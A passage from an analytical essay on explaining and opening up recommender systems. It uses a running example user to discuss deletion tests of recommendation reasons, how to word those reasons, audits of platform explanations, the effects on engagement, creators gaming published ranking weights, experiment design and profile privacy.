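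Barkan and colleagues relay similar criticisms of early versions of these tests, which did not separate items that supported a recommendation from items that counted against it, and which removed a fixed percentage of the history, however long it was. They test two, three or four deletions, which is much closer to what an app would show. Nguyen and colleagues add that items lower in a top-five list are generally easier to dislodge, so results for the whole list can look better than results for the first item.

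SPINRec's results also call for some caution, because part of its lead over other methods may come from extra attempts. It tries several baselines and keeps the one that does best on a deletion measure, and the researchers then judge it by such measures. This search is legitimate, because each trial runs the real recommender, but the other methods didn't get several attempts. A fairer comparison would give every method the same number of runs.

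### Causes the test can miss

Suppose Ana's travel videos have moved her embedding towards videos of Sicily, and the app would not have retrieved the cooking school clip without them. Her love of cooking then put the clip first among the candidates. A tester who deletes the travel videos and scores the same candidates again will wrongly conclude that travel didn't matter, because the clip will still be in first place.

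The published tests can't detect this. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, have the recommender score every item the person hasn't yet used, so there is no separate retrieval stage. To test a real feed, the builder has to rerun the whole process, including retrieval and the fixed rules that follow ranking. Doing this for every reason would take too much computation, but a builder can do it for a sample. For the other reasons, the app can log which source supplied each clip and mention the source when it was decisive.

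Traces of a video may also remain elsewhere after it is deleted from the input. If the app stores an embedding for Ana and updates it once a night, the deletion changes nothing until the next update, and a test run before then will understate the video's effect. The network may also have learned from her viewing. ACCENT uses influence values to account for training, but these are only estimates.

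Near-duplicates are a problem here too, because deleting any one of Ana's five pasta clips may not change the score. The tester has to delete all five to reveal their effect. But a large deletion can leave a history unlike any in the network's training data, and a sudden drop in the score may then reflect that unfamiliarity rather than the importance of the missing videos.

The test also ignores how a reason is worded and checks only the videos it refers to. "Because you watched three videos about Sicily" and "because you are planning to move to Sicily" may refer to the same three videos and so get the same result, even though Ana isn't planning to move.

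## Wording reasons and testing them on people

Tests have shown that the clip about the Sicilian cooking school reached Ana's feed mainly because she had watched three videos about Sicily, and because people who watch those videos tend to watch this one too. Dozens of smaller influences contributed, but there is room for only one line under the clip. The designer has to choose a cause, put it into words, and then find out whether the line helped Ana understand the recommendation, which is harder than finding out whether she liked the line.

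### Picking one cause out of dozens

A reason can be honest even if it leaves out most of the causes. *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an advertiser who wants to reach people interested in both koalas and kangaroos. A notice that names only koalas is incomplete, but that may be acceptable because short notices are easier to read. A notice that names wallabies is incorrect. "The advertiser may want to reach people interested in wallabies" is misleading because it suggests a false reason, and "may" makes it hard to disprove.

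The researchers then tested Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" notices by running their own advertisements aimed at volunteers, so they knew the true criteria. Each notice named at most one criterion, however many they had used. Facebook chose demographic criteria over interests, and interests over behaviour. Within each category, it chose the criterion that applied to the most people. This rule favours the least informative criterion. An advertiser targeting people with a sensitive trait could hide this by adding a second criterion that almost everybody meets, because the notice might then mention only that one.

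A feed should do roughly the opposite. The app can start with the causes that passed a deletion test and discard any that apply to nearly every clip or user. Ana's language setting may be necessary for everything in her feed, but it doesn't explain why she got this clip instead of another. The app can then group near-duplicates, such as the three Sicily videos, and name the group with the largest effect. If the clip needed both her cooking and her travel viewing, the displayed reason should mention both.

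Listing every reason for a recommendation may not help. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, a 2026 study of software agents rather than recommenders, found that full explanations lowered trust compared with no explanation, possibly because they were too long or complex. Explanations that compared the agent's action with an alternative produced more trust than full ones, although people didn't consistently prefer them. The comparison probably works only if the reader already had that alternative in mind. For example, "This ranked above a football clip" would puzzle Ana, who never expected football.

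### Three ways to rewrite a vague reason

"Popular with people like you" is a typical vague reason. A user can't check it and may misread it, thinking it means people of her age or background when the app compared viewing histories. A dot.LA journalist who tried TikTok's "why this video" tool got similar reasons for a Christmas sangria recipe, "you shared similar videos" and "this video is popular in your country".

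The table rewrites the line in three increasingly specific forms, using an invented video title and invented figures.

| Wording | What it gains | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| "Popular with people who watch Italian cooking" | Names an interest that Ana can find in her profile and correct | Fits hundreds of other clips and leaves out travel |
| "People who finished the Sicily videos you watched this week often finish this one" | Refers to viewing she remembers and can check | Shows anyone looking at her phone what she has been watching |
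| "You finished *A Morning in Palermo* on Tuesday. People who finish it are three times as likely as others to finish this clip. Without it, you would not have seen this." | Identifies the exact video to remove and makes a claim the app can test | Takes longer to read, may be out of date within hours, and could reveal other people's viewing if few have watched the Palermo video |

The app can use each of these only if its records support it. The last sentence of the longest version will often fail the deletion test, and then the app has to leave that sentence out.

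For most clips, I would show the Italian cooking line on the screen and put the named video one tap away. If a clip was recommended because of a video about divorce or an illness, the visible line should be even vaguer.

Some evidence suggests that people like labels written for them. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) reports surveys of users of a video platform. Among those asked to compare interests written by a language model with topics from a database of known subjects, 57% preferred the written interests and 20% rated the two equally. In a separate survey of thousands of users, over 80% found that the written label summarised their videos very or extremely closely, while 71% were strongly interested in seeing more on the topic. Accurate labels are therefore not always welcome, and a reason based on one should come with a way to object.

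### Putting the control beside the reason

*Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, which appeared in 2025 and was presented at the CHI conference in 2026, describes a clickable mock-up of a TikTok-like app that Wu and four colleagues built. A coloured icon on each post shows which kind of data, such as demographics or past interactions, contributed most to the recommendation. Sliders in the settings change how much each kind counts. If someone raises the slider for interactions, more posts should carry the green interactions icon, so the person can see that the change worked.

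The 19 participants generally thought being told nothing was the worst option. But one said that information without control gave only an "illusion of control", and another warned that a notice people can't edit may feel more like surveillance. The mock-up also had a diary showing how a person's actions had changed their feed. Five participants found it informative, five felt watched or uneasy, and five complained that they couldn't act on it, for example by deleting entries.

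A reason is more useful if it leads to a control over the cause it names. Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, sorted Facebook's advertising notices by this standard. A notice that names an interest leads to the "See less" control for that topic. One that names an activity, such as visiting a shop's website, leads to a setting for leaving that advertiser's audience. One that gives only the user's age, language or country leads to no useful control. Ana's app could likewise offer "Stop using these videos" when a recommendation is based on her viewing and "Unfollow" when it is based on her following the cook.

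The button's wording should also make its effect clear, so "Show fewer videos about Sicily" is better than "Manage preferences". In *Designing Usable Controls for Customizable Social Media Feeds*, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) describe earlier research on Facebook in which people tended to leave settings alone if the effects were unclear. Some never looked for a control because they assumed that what they wanted was impossible. Their own system, PILOT, puts its controls inside a Bluesky feed so that people can adjust the feed while they browse.

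The best time to show a reason is less clear. Some of Wu's participants wanted to check the icons, while others thought this would be a chore. They suggested showing the information after someone likes a post, or in a monthly summary. I would keep the reason one tap away for ordinary clips and show it automatically when the app tests a clip on a new interest, because that is when Ana is most likely to wonder why she is seeing it.

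### Reasons that sell and reasons that inform

Designers have long judged reasons by whether people accept the recommendation. In 2000, Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl showed 21 versions of an explanation to users of the film site MovieLens and asked how likely they would be to see the recommended film. The most successful version was a simple bar chart of how people with similar tastes had rated it.

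Bilgic and Mooney tested a similar chart with book recommendations in 2005, using the two-rating method described earlier. Participants gave the second rating after looking at the book's Amazon page, so they didn't have to read the whole book. The chart led people to overrate the books. This makes sense because the recommender picks items that similar people liked, so the chart will look favourable for almost everything it recommends. Explanations that listed keywords from a book's description, or the user's own past ratings that had influenced the choice, gave a more accurate impression.

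A reason can also include a drawback. For Ana, the app might add "This is 20 minutes long, and you usually watch shorter videos". Polleti, de Souza and Cozman (2020), in *Why should I not follow you?*, built a recommender that shows reasons for and against each item. In their experiment, this improved trust, engagement and persuasion. A company may therefore be able to be candid without losing sales, but greater persuasion doesn't show that people chose better.

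### What recent user studies measured

Wu and colleagues asked participants to rate transparency and control on a five-point scale, first for the recommenders they already used and then for the mock-up. The average rating rose from 2.95 to 4.63 for transparency and from 2.77 to 4.51 for control. The test statistic for transparency is the highest possible with 19 people, so every participant rated the mock-up higher on transparency.

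The differences are large, but the mock-up had no working recommender behind it. Participants compared their general memories of real apps with a demonstration that a researcher had just walked them through. The scores therefore reflect how the design made them feel, and the study could not test whether the sliders worked. Most participants were in their twenties or early thirties, and many studied or worked in technology. When choosing one feature to keep, 14 of the 19 picked either a way to see unfamiliar content or a set of switchable modes, neither of which is mainly an explanation.

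Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Authoring the Self*, tested editable profiles on a real service. For eight weeks, MovieLens offered 1,775 active users a page with three short texts, one each on their recent tastes, the films they had long enjoyed and the films they disliked. A language model wrote the texts from each user's ratings, and users could rewrite them. Of those users, 216 (12%) made at least one edit, averaging 1.89 edits each.

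Three researchers checked 100 sets of summaries and judged 98% consistent with the groups of film tags behind them. Many users still didn't recognise themselves in their summaries. One had rated films chosen by the people they watched with, and others saw directors they had never heard of. One summary stated that the user generally disliked films starring Michael J. Fox, Michael Keaton or Michael Moore, and the user deleted the first two names. People who edited their summaries cut over half of the sentences about dislikes but kept nearly two-thirds of those about long-term likes, so designers should probably ask users before displaying a dislike.

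Participants also reported that the summaries did little to help them understand their recommendations, which is unsurprising because the summaries had no influence on the recommendations. Only 26 people completed the final survey, and all of them were editors, meaning users who had edited their profiles. Editors also viewed and rated more films on the site than other users, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier activity. But there was no randomly chosen control group, and the editors may have been getting more interested in films anyway. The comparison group was everyone who had not edited, which may include people who never opened the page.

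*Reading News with a Purpose* (Sullivan, Bountouridis and colleagues, 2019), a study with the Dutch financial newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, came closer to testing whether a visible profile changes what people want to read. The researchers selected four very different profiles from the reading histories of 100 of the newspaper's users. They tested the profiles on 58 American crowd workers rather than on the newspaper's readers. Each worker chose the profile closest to their own interests and saw it as a map of familiar and unfamiliar topics.

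The participants then picked three topics to read about next, once to broaden their horizons and once to discover the unexplored. They picked less familiar topics for the second goal, a statistically significant difference (average familiarity scores were 1.00 and 1.01), but the topics' similarity to their existing interests didn't change significantly. Everyone saw the map under both goals, so the experiment shows that a stated goal can influence what people intend to read, but not that the explained profile did. It also didn't measure what they went on to read.

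### How empty explanations raise trust

If trust rises when an app adds reasons, the content of those reasons may not be the cause. Researchers test this with placebic explanations, which look like explanations but contain no useful information, such as "Our algorithm selected this clip because it matches your results." *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews several such studies. In one, real and placebic explanations in a recommender for healthy choices changed people's trust in the same way. In another, placebic explanations made people much more likely to agree with an AI classifier than no explanation did. Some studies found an effect only when people thought the explanation came from a human.

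The paper also describes an experiment with chess puzzles in which people received either placebic explanations or actionable ones, which they could use. Those who received actionable explanations did significantly better on tests. Testing what people can do may therefore reveal a difference that we would miss by asking them about trust.

*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) found that explanations in the form of rules, charts and text all raised trust in software that suggests which settings to try next. *Trust Me on This* (2026) showed people pairs of AI answers, one objectively better than the other, and found that their trust did not always match the quality. Neither study was about recommenders, but there is little reason to expect people to be more careful with recommended videos. According to research reviewed in *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), people often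 trust algorithmic recommendations without any explanation, and plausible advice can lead them to believe false information, especially on subjects they know little about.

Some of Wu's participants said that knowing the platform had controls made them trust it more, even if they never used the controls or weren't sure they worked. A company could therefore gain the same trust with controls that do nothing.

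### What audits of real reasons have found

Reasons on real platforms have sometimes been false. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, ran automated accounts on TikTok and compared the app's reasons with what each account had done. TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it recommended to one account that had never posted a comment. The explanations also always included some generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country".

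The 34% comes from one account and one reason, so it isn't TikTok's overall error rate. But it is damning, because the app could have caught this mistake by checking whether the account had any comments. The tool still gave the same general types of reason in 2025, and only a new audit could show whether it has stopped citing nonexistent comments.

Facebook's notices have changed more. In their 2018 study, Andreou and colleagues collected 26,173 advertisements and their explanations from 35 users, and also ran their own campaigns. The notices also listed possible criteria that the advertiser had never chosen. For example, location always appeared as a possible criterion, even when the researchers hadn't specified one. If an advertiser used information bought from a data broker, the notice named the broker but not the type of information, such as income or home ownership. According to Quartz,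 Facebook later stopped offering advertisers this broker data, so that problem no longer arose. In 2023, Facebook added a section to the notices on the user activity that had influenced an advertisement.

By early 2024, Meta's AI had taken over more of the ad targeting. Castleman and Korolova collected 3,868 ads from 201 Facebook users. Of the ads for local businesses or services, 67% came with only generic reasons, such as being an adult in the United States. These notices may still be true, since the advertiser may have set only those criteria and left Meta's software to find the local customers. In that case, though, the notice omits how the software chose the user, the part that matters most to the user.

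The researchers also asked a randomly chosen half of the participants to select "See less" for advertisements about parenting or weight control. The table shows the average share of related advertisements before the change and about two weeks later.

| Topic and group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Parenting, "See less" | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| Parenting, no change | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| Weight control, "See less" | 3.8% | 11.4% |
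| Weight control, no change | 2.9% | 16.1% |

The increases may partly reflect the study's design, since the researchers sent participants who had seen no related advertisements to relevant companies' websites. Both comparisons favour "See less", but neither difference was statistically significant. With at most 22 advertisements per person, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. It does show that the control fell far short of reliably stopping related advertisements. Most of those that still appeared came with only generic reasons, so someone who had asked to see fewer would not have learned why they kept appearing.

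The newest audit, *A Year Under the DSA* (Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, 2026), examined 48,511 notices for advertisements in Germany on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X, collected up to March 2025. The Digital Services Act requires more for advertisements than for ordinary posts, and platforms must give each user meaningful information about the main criteria behind each advertisement. Facebook and Instagram gave fairly consistent and detailed reasons, while YouTube's were largely generic and left out some criteria. X was in between, and sometimes told users the reason was "not available".

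The researchers also compared the notices with the public advertisement databases that the platforms must keep. On Google, which owns YouTube, 46.5% of the criteria shown to users were missing from the database, and on X, 28.9% were. Any company could easily run the same check on its own records. If two records differ on why someone saw an advertisement, at least one of them is incomplete or wrong.

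### What to measure

To find out whether reasons inform people, a designer should randomly assign users to see no reasons, placebic reasons, or real ones. *From latent factors to language* (2025), a study of explanations for film recommendations, used separate groups because asking people to compare explanations implies that some must be better than others. Its questionnaire asked people whether they agreed that the explanation helped them understand the system in broad terms. This is worth asking, but people can mistakenly believe that they understand the system.

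A better test of understanding is to ask people to predict what the system will do. The app could ask Ana, "If you removed *A Morning in Palermo* from your history, would this clip still be in your feed?" It can then rerun the recommender and check her answer. Suppose each person answers ten such questions, half of which have the answer "yes", and the groups get these invented results:

| Reasons shown | Correct predictions out of 10 | Reported trust out of 7 |
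|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| Placebic | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Real | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Guessing would give 5 correct answers. People learned something about the system from the real reasons and almost nothing from the placebic ones, but their trust scores were nearly the same for both. A company that compared only real reasons with no reasons would attribute the whole increase in trust to the content of the real reasons, although most of it came from showing any text at all.

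The designer should also use Bilgic and Mooney's two ratings to measure whether people choose better, looking at the size of each person's error as well as the average difference. If Ana expects five stars and later gives three, while her brother expects one star and later gives three, the average difference is zero even though both were wrong by two stars.

Trust is still worth recording if the test includes some bad recommendations. The designer could mix in a few clips that the recommender ranks poorly for each person and give accurate reasons why they appeared. People who understand the reasons should trust these recommendations less than the others. If they trust them just as much, the higher trust score is a warning, and the designer should rewrite the reasons before showing them to anyone else.

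## Measuring what openness does to engagement

Suppose Ana's app now has a readable profile, edits that work, and recommendation reasons that have passed their tests. Before releasing these features to everyone, its managers will want to know whether people will use the app more or less. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) explains that social platforms need content that makes people stay and look at advertisements, because advertisers pay for attention.

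### Two predictions

Some people expect openness to reduce engagement, because certain topics hold people's attention even when they don't really want to see them. If Ana watches clips of celebrity feuds every night and regrets it, a delete button lets her remove the topic from her profile, and the app loses the time she spent watching them. Others expect openness to increase engagement in the long run, because they think Ana will keep an app she doesn't regret using and will try more unfamiliar clips if she knows why she is seeing them.

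Both can be right about the same person. Suppose Ana watches for 60 minutes on each of 190 days a year. After deleting the feuds, she watches for 57 minutes a day but opens the app on 200 days, so her yearly total stays at 11,400 minutes. A two-week experiment on many people like her could easily detect the 5% drop in viewing time per day of use, but it would probably end before the extra visits began.

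| Measure | If openness costs engagement | If openness pays in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing time per visit | Falls, especially among people who delete absorbing topics | May fall |
| Visits after several months | Stay the same or fall | Rise |
| Reported satisfaction | May rise, but without more visits | Rises, and more visits follow |

Only the second row clearly separates the two predictions. To fill it in, a company has to randomly assign people, follow them for months, and count all their use of the app.

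### What Meta's figures show

Guo and colleagues report how Instagram users responded to videos that matched an interest they had declared. They compared these videos with the same users' other recommendations and with videos people watched through Instagram's search.

| Measure for matched videos | Compared with other recommendations | Compared with search results |
|---|---|---|
| Like rate | 11.55%, against 9.90% | 1.9 times as high |
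| Positive taps on content controls per negative tap | 6.44, against 2.95 | – |
| Skips within three seconds | 1.6 percentage points higher | 8.4 percentage points lower |
| Viewing time per video | 10% lower | 26% higher |

People approved of the matched videos more than their other recommendations but spent less time watching them, so both sides can find support in this result. We would expect this pattern if people ask for videos that are good for them and then watch something else.

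However, the comparison is between videos rather than between people with and without the controls, so it can't show what the controls themselves did. Videos about watercolours, for example, may be shorter than the average recommendation. Meta also boosts matches for new interests because its ordinary ranking would place them too low, so we should expect some of them to hold attention less well. And someone who has just asked for painting may tap "like" partly to influence later recommendations.

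The figures also don't measure the effect on total use, but we can estimate how large it might be. Suppose matched videos make up 5% of a feed and cause a 10% drop in viewing time per video. Total viewing time would then fall by 0.05 × 10% = 0.5%, not counting any effect on return visits. For someone who watches for an hour a day, that is 18 seconds a day. If matched videos made up 20% of the feed, the loss would be 2%.

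Even this estimate assumes that people watch a fixed number of videos, but Ana may have a fixed 20 minutes on a train and spend the time she saves on another clip. It also assumes that a matched video replaces an average one. In practice, it probably replaces a clip that was only just good enough to appear, so the loss would be smaller.

In one of Meta's randomised experiments, a better method of finding new videos for old requests increased "user days with explicit-interest delivery" by 2.43%. This measure counts the days on which someone received at least one matching video. It can rise even if nobody opens Instagram more often, so the increase is not evidence of more return visits.

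### Trials of visible reasons

The evidence is better for visible reasons than for transparent profiles, because a company can easily show a line of text to half its users and compare them with the rest. By 2018, Spotify's home page arranged music in shelves, each with an explanation. *Explore, Exploit, and Explain* (McInerney, Lacker and colleagues, 2018) describes a system called Bart that learned which items and explanations to show each listener.

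Bart sometimes tried combinations whose results were uncertain. This helps because a system that always chose the current leader might abandon an equally good item because of bad luck. For example, if two items each have a one-in-ten chance of being streamed each time they are shown, they will have the same number of streams after ten showings each only 31.3% of the time.

The researchers tested Bart on Spotify users. Every shelf already had an explanation, so the experiment tested which explanation to show, not whether explanations help. Bart learned from streams, and the researchers asked whether streams closely approximate satisfaction.

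Spotify has since made stronger claims. According to Meta's *How Spotify is using Llama to create personalized recommendations* (2024), people were four times more likely to engage with a creator's work when told why Spotify had recommended it. ZenML, a software company that summarises such projects, makes the weaker claim that people were "up to" four times more likely to click "in some cases", especially on niche material. A Spotify employee told Michigan Public (2024) that listeners skip a song less often when they know why it was recommended, but the company declined to share its research. So outsiders can't tell how typical the fourfold increase was, or whether those listeners came back more often.

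Two trials give more detail. *Explainable Recommendations at Scale* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one from YouTube Music, and *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Netflix.

| | YouTube Music | Netflix |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Reasons written by a language model, against templates such as "For Fans of" an artist | Reasons written by a language model, against none |
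| Length | Two weeks | Five weeks |
| Where | One shelf of new music on the home page | The mobile app |
| Main result | Engagement with the shelf up 22.43% | Viewing of titles new to the member up 0.2% |
| Other result | Discovery measure for the shelf up 8.07% | Sessions in which the member found something to play up 0.3% |

The YouTube version also added new artists to the shelf, so the 22.43% gain in engagement could have come from better recommendations. Liu and colleagues checked this by switching off one part at a time for some users. Engagement fell almost as much without the new reasons as it did without the whole system, but it barely changed without the new source of artists. The reasons therefore produced most of the gain, though the discovery measure depended on both parts.

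YouTube and Netflix measured different things, so YouTube's gain, which looks about a hundred times larger, isn't directly comparable to Netflix's. If a shelf accounts for 1% of all listening, a 22% rise on that shelf adds 0.22% to the total, or nothing if listening elsewhere on the page falls by the same amount. Liu and colleagues don't report total listening. Kong and colleagues report only the measures they considered most relevant to discovery, which don't include total hours or cancelled subscriptions.

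Neither trial tested faithful reasons. YouTube's old templates had a real connection to the selection, because a song reached the shelf only if it was similar enough to something the listener knew. In the new version, a language model explains why an artist should suit the listener, and software attaches this explanation to the artist's songs, including those the ordinary recommender found for other reasons. Netflix writes explanations for each title, and another model picks the most suitable one for each member. One example compares a holiday romance with *My Secret Santa*. The comparison may be accurate, but it doesn't come from the model that ranked the film.

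These results suggest that a plausible reason for a recommendation can increase engagement. They give a company no evidence that a faithful reason, one that reflects how the system actually chose the item, would increase it further, so there is cause to worry that the market won't reward honesty.

The effect may also differ in a feed like Ana's, where a clip may start playing before she has read anything and she can leave it with one swipe. Someone choosing a film can read the reason before committing two hours to it. In *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (2025), an experiment with 759 people, reasons that referred to a participant's own tastes increased the intention to watch a film more than generic ones did, although too much detail felt redundant.

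In an experiment on dating sites, explanations that covered both people's likely interest worked better than ordinary ones when accepting a match had a significant cost, and worse when the cost was negligible, according to ACM RecSys' *Paper Session 1*. This suggests that the effect of an explanation depends partly on the cost of accepting the recommendation, so results from films, music or dating may be a poor guide to short videos.

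### What people click on and what they say they want

The argument that controls will reduce engagement depends on a difference between what people choose and what they watch. Good evidence shows that ranking by predicted engagement increases engagement. In a seven-week experiment in 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) randomly assigned American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one. People who moved to the algorithmic feed became more active. A control that moves the feed away from such ranking could therefore reduce activity.

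But people don't necessarily prefer the posts that make them more active. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users and the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, without being told which feed it came from.

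Users rated the algorithm's tweets very slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18 standard deviations. Its political tweets also expressed much more anger. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased time on the site, so people spent more time with a feed whose political content they liked less.

The researchers also built a third feed from the ten tweets that each reader had rated highest. It contained less anger and less hostility between political groups, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the reader's opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets by choosing the less hostile one, they greatly reduced hostility without adding more tweets from the reader's own side.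 Each reader's feed drew on only about twenty tweets, so a platform with millions might get different results.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) later asked about values instead of individual posts. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, they surveyed 715 American users of X about 19 values, such as tolerance and hedonism, and collected their feeds. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to reflect the users' values, but the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with those values.

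Replies seem to explain much of this mismatch, because people often reply to posts they object to. 404 Media reports that replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but the algorithm appeared to learn more from them than from more common actions. The study was observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch. X has also changed how it treats predicted replies since the researchers collected their data in autumn 2024.

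If replies are the main problem, a platform might improve people's feeds by changing how it uses that one rare signal, without losing much other activity. Ranking feeds entirely by stated values would be a bigger change. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), people chose which values their feeds should favour, and the resulting order did not correlate with that of their engagement-based feeds. According to Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), Epstein's team has built a browser extension that re-ranks feeds in a similar way, but Epstein warns that it could just echo people's tastes.

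These studies show that the gap exists, but not what would happen if people could close it. A Northwestern University study (2026) compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed, and a feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and very frequent posters. Over two months, the third feed reduced people's exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. This is evidence that a feed can be improved without becoming duller, although how much people enjoy a feed may not match how many minutes they spend watching it.

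Interest tags may capture only part of what people want. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) distinguished news that attracts engagement from news an ideal feed should favour. They also thought about the balance of the whole feed, which is hard to adjust by deleting tags one at a time.

### How many people open the controls

A profile editor can't change total engagement much if few users open it. Guo and colleagues don't say what share of Instagram users have opened Your Algorithm. Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely receive signals from surveys or buttons such as "Do not recommend", which is one reason they rely on engagement.

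The best available figure comes from MovieLens, where 12% of active users edited their written profiles. People who visit a site to rate films probably enjoy describing their tastes more than most, so the figure for a video app is likely to be lower. More people probably open their profiles than edit them.

Low uptake reduces the commercial risk. If 5% of users edit their profiles and watch 10% less as a result, average viewing time falls by 0.5%. But low uptake also reduces the benefits because, as Trattner points out, better controls don't help people who never open the settings.

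Low uptake also makes the effect harder to measure, because it shrinks the average change across all users. Halving the size of an effect quadruples the number of people an experiment needs, so detecting a 0.5% drop in the average takes about 400 times as many people as detecting a 10% drop. Comparing users who edit their profiles with those who don't doesn't solve this, since the two groups may have differed from the start.

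People see recommendation reasons without opening anything, whereas few people edit their profiles. A small change in how people respond to reasons can therefore affect total use more than a large change among those who edit their profiles.

### Whether creators will game an open system

Openness can also change what people post. X's August weights gave a predicted link copy 40 times the weight of a like, so a cook who reads them might end every recipe with "Copy the link and send it to a friend". If enough people do, the model learns to predict more copies for that cook's posts, and the posts rise in other people's feeds even though the recipes haven't improved.

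Milli and colleagues point out that an algorithm changes what people produce by rewarding some kinds of content. X's labels for posts that solicit replies suggest that enough creators were chasing replies to cause a problem. Twitter had published a large weight for replies in 2023, but creators could also have noticed that posts with many replies got more views, so the labels don't show that publishing the weights caused the problem.

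Creators can work out hidden rules in the same way. An agency with forty accounts could post the same recipe with two endings, compare the views, and learn within weeks that shared links help. A home baker with one account can't run that test. Publishing the weights gives the baker the same information and lets outsiders object when a platform rewards something harmful. But it also saves the agency from having to experiment and lets every spammer learn of a change on the day it happens.

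To estimate the effect of publication, a researcher could measure the share of posts that ask readers to copy a link before and after X published its working weights in August, and do the same on a platform that published nothing. If the share rose from 1% to 3% on X and from 1% to 1.5% on the other platform, publication might account for about 1.5 percentage points of the increase on X. The researcher would have to check that the share had been following similar trends on both platforms before August.

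A visible profile carries less risk than a published formula, because only Ana needs to see hers. Creators can still open accounts, add "watercolour painting" to their profiles, and study which clips appear. If the system reserves top positions for new interests, they could fill those positions with low-effort clips that merely mention watercolours.

The app can make this harder by checking what a video shows instead of trusting its caption, as Meta did when it tested its matches. A dull video about watercolours would still pass, so the app also needs to measure whether people who asked for the topic were glad to see the video.

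### An experiment that could decide

A company could test the two predictions by randomly assigning users to five versions of its app.

| Version | Profile | Line under each clip |
|---|---|---|
| Current app | Hidden | None |
| Empty line | Hidden | "Recommended for you" |
| Reasons | Hidden | A reason that has passed a deletion test |
| Profile | Visible and editable | None |
| Both | Visible and editable | A reason that has passed a deletion test |

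The empty line serves as a placebo reason. The versions with only a profile or only reasons show what each contributes on its own. The last version shows whether the two work better together, which they might if people use the reasons to find mistakes in their profiles.

People who choose to look at their profiles may be keener users than those who don't, so the app should also invite a randomly chosen half of the people with visible profiles to look at them. Suppose the invitation raises the share who look from 3% to 18%, and average viewing time is 0.3% lower in the invited half. If the invitation affects viewing only by getting people to open their profiles, the 15% it persuaded watched about 2% less, since 0.3 ÷ 0.15 = 2.

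The experiment should last 26 weeks. That is much longer than the trials at YouTube and Netflix, but people need time to get used to the controls, and measuring retention requires waiting to see who leaves or returns.

The two main measures are total viewing time over the 26 weeks and the number of days each person opened the app during the last 13. Both must include everyone in the original groups, with zero use recorded after a person leaves. Otherwise, a version that drove away its least enthusiastic users would seem to increase average use. Each month, the company should also ask a random sample in every group whether their time on the app was well spent, and check whether deleted topics have reappeared.

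The experiment has to be large. Suppose the true loss of viewing time is 0.5%, and the company wants to rule out a loss of more than 1%. If viewing times vary between people by about 1.5 times the average, the usual formula gives

people per version ≈ 15.7 × (1.5 ÷ 0.005)² ≈ 1.4 million

for an 80% chance of success. Using each person's earlier viewing to predict their later viewing can reduce this number considerably. A smaller service could still measure satisfaction and how many people open the controls, but it couldn't settle a difference of half a percent.

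Randomising users won't show whether creators are gaming the recommender, because creators make the same clip for everybody. To measure gaming, the company would have to publish its weights in some countries before others, choosing countries whose creators have largely separate audiences.

The company should write down its stopping rule before the experiment starts. If managers check the results every week and stop at the first significant drop, they have 26 chances to mistake random variation for a real effect. They should look at the main measures only in weeks 8 and 16, and end a version early only if the entire 99.9% confidence interval for the change in days of use is worse than a 2% loss. A fall in viewing time alone is not a reason to stop, because both sides expect it may happen. If a version has a fault, such as showing a false reason or bringing back a deleted topic, the company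 should pause that version immediately until engineers have fixed it.

After 26 weeks, the company should keep a version if the 95% confidence interval rules out a loss of viewing time greater than 1%, and either satisfaction or days of use has clearly risen. If the whole interval shows a loss greater than 1%, the company can decide whether openness is worth the lost viewing time. If the interval includes a 1% loss, the result is inconclusive, and extending the experiment until the result looks better would break the rule.

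## Protecting privacy when the profile becomes readable

Suppose a company gives every user a visible profile. Ana opens hers and finds the tag "fertility treatment" between "Italian cooking" and "watercolour painting". She has told nobody about the treatment. The app inferred it from about thirty clips she watched late at night. She can now delete the tag, but anyone who opens the page before then can read it too.

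The company learns nothing new about Ana by releasing the profile, but other people can now learn about her much more easily. Her partner can read the tag in a second, instead of having to scroll through thousands of watched clips and notice the thirty that mattered. A thief who copies the company's records gains less from the tag, because a language model could summarise the raw viewing log almost as well. The added risk therefore comes mostly from people who can pick up Ana's phone or log in to her account, and designers should protect the profile against them first.

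### Who might read it

Some tags state a sensitive fact, and others let a reader guess one. "Ramadan recipes" suggests a person's religion, "coming-out stories" their sexual orientation and "trade union news" their political views, although the person may just be curious about the topic.

Guesses about rare traits are often wrong, even when the system seems accurate. Suppose 1% of an app's 100,000 users are having fertility treatment. The app correctly tags 90% of them and wrongly tags 5% of everyone else. That makes 900 correct tags and 4,950 wrong ones, so about 85% of the people with the tag are not having treatment. An employer who sees the tag won't know this. The high accuracy that users reported for Meta's displayed interests is an average over all kinds of tags, so it is weak evidence that tags like this one are accurate.

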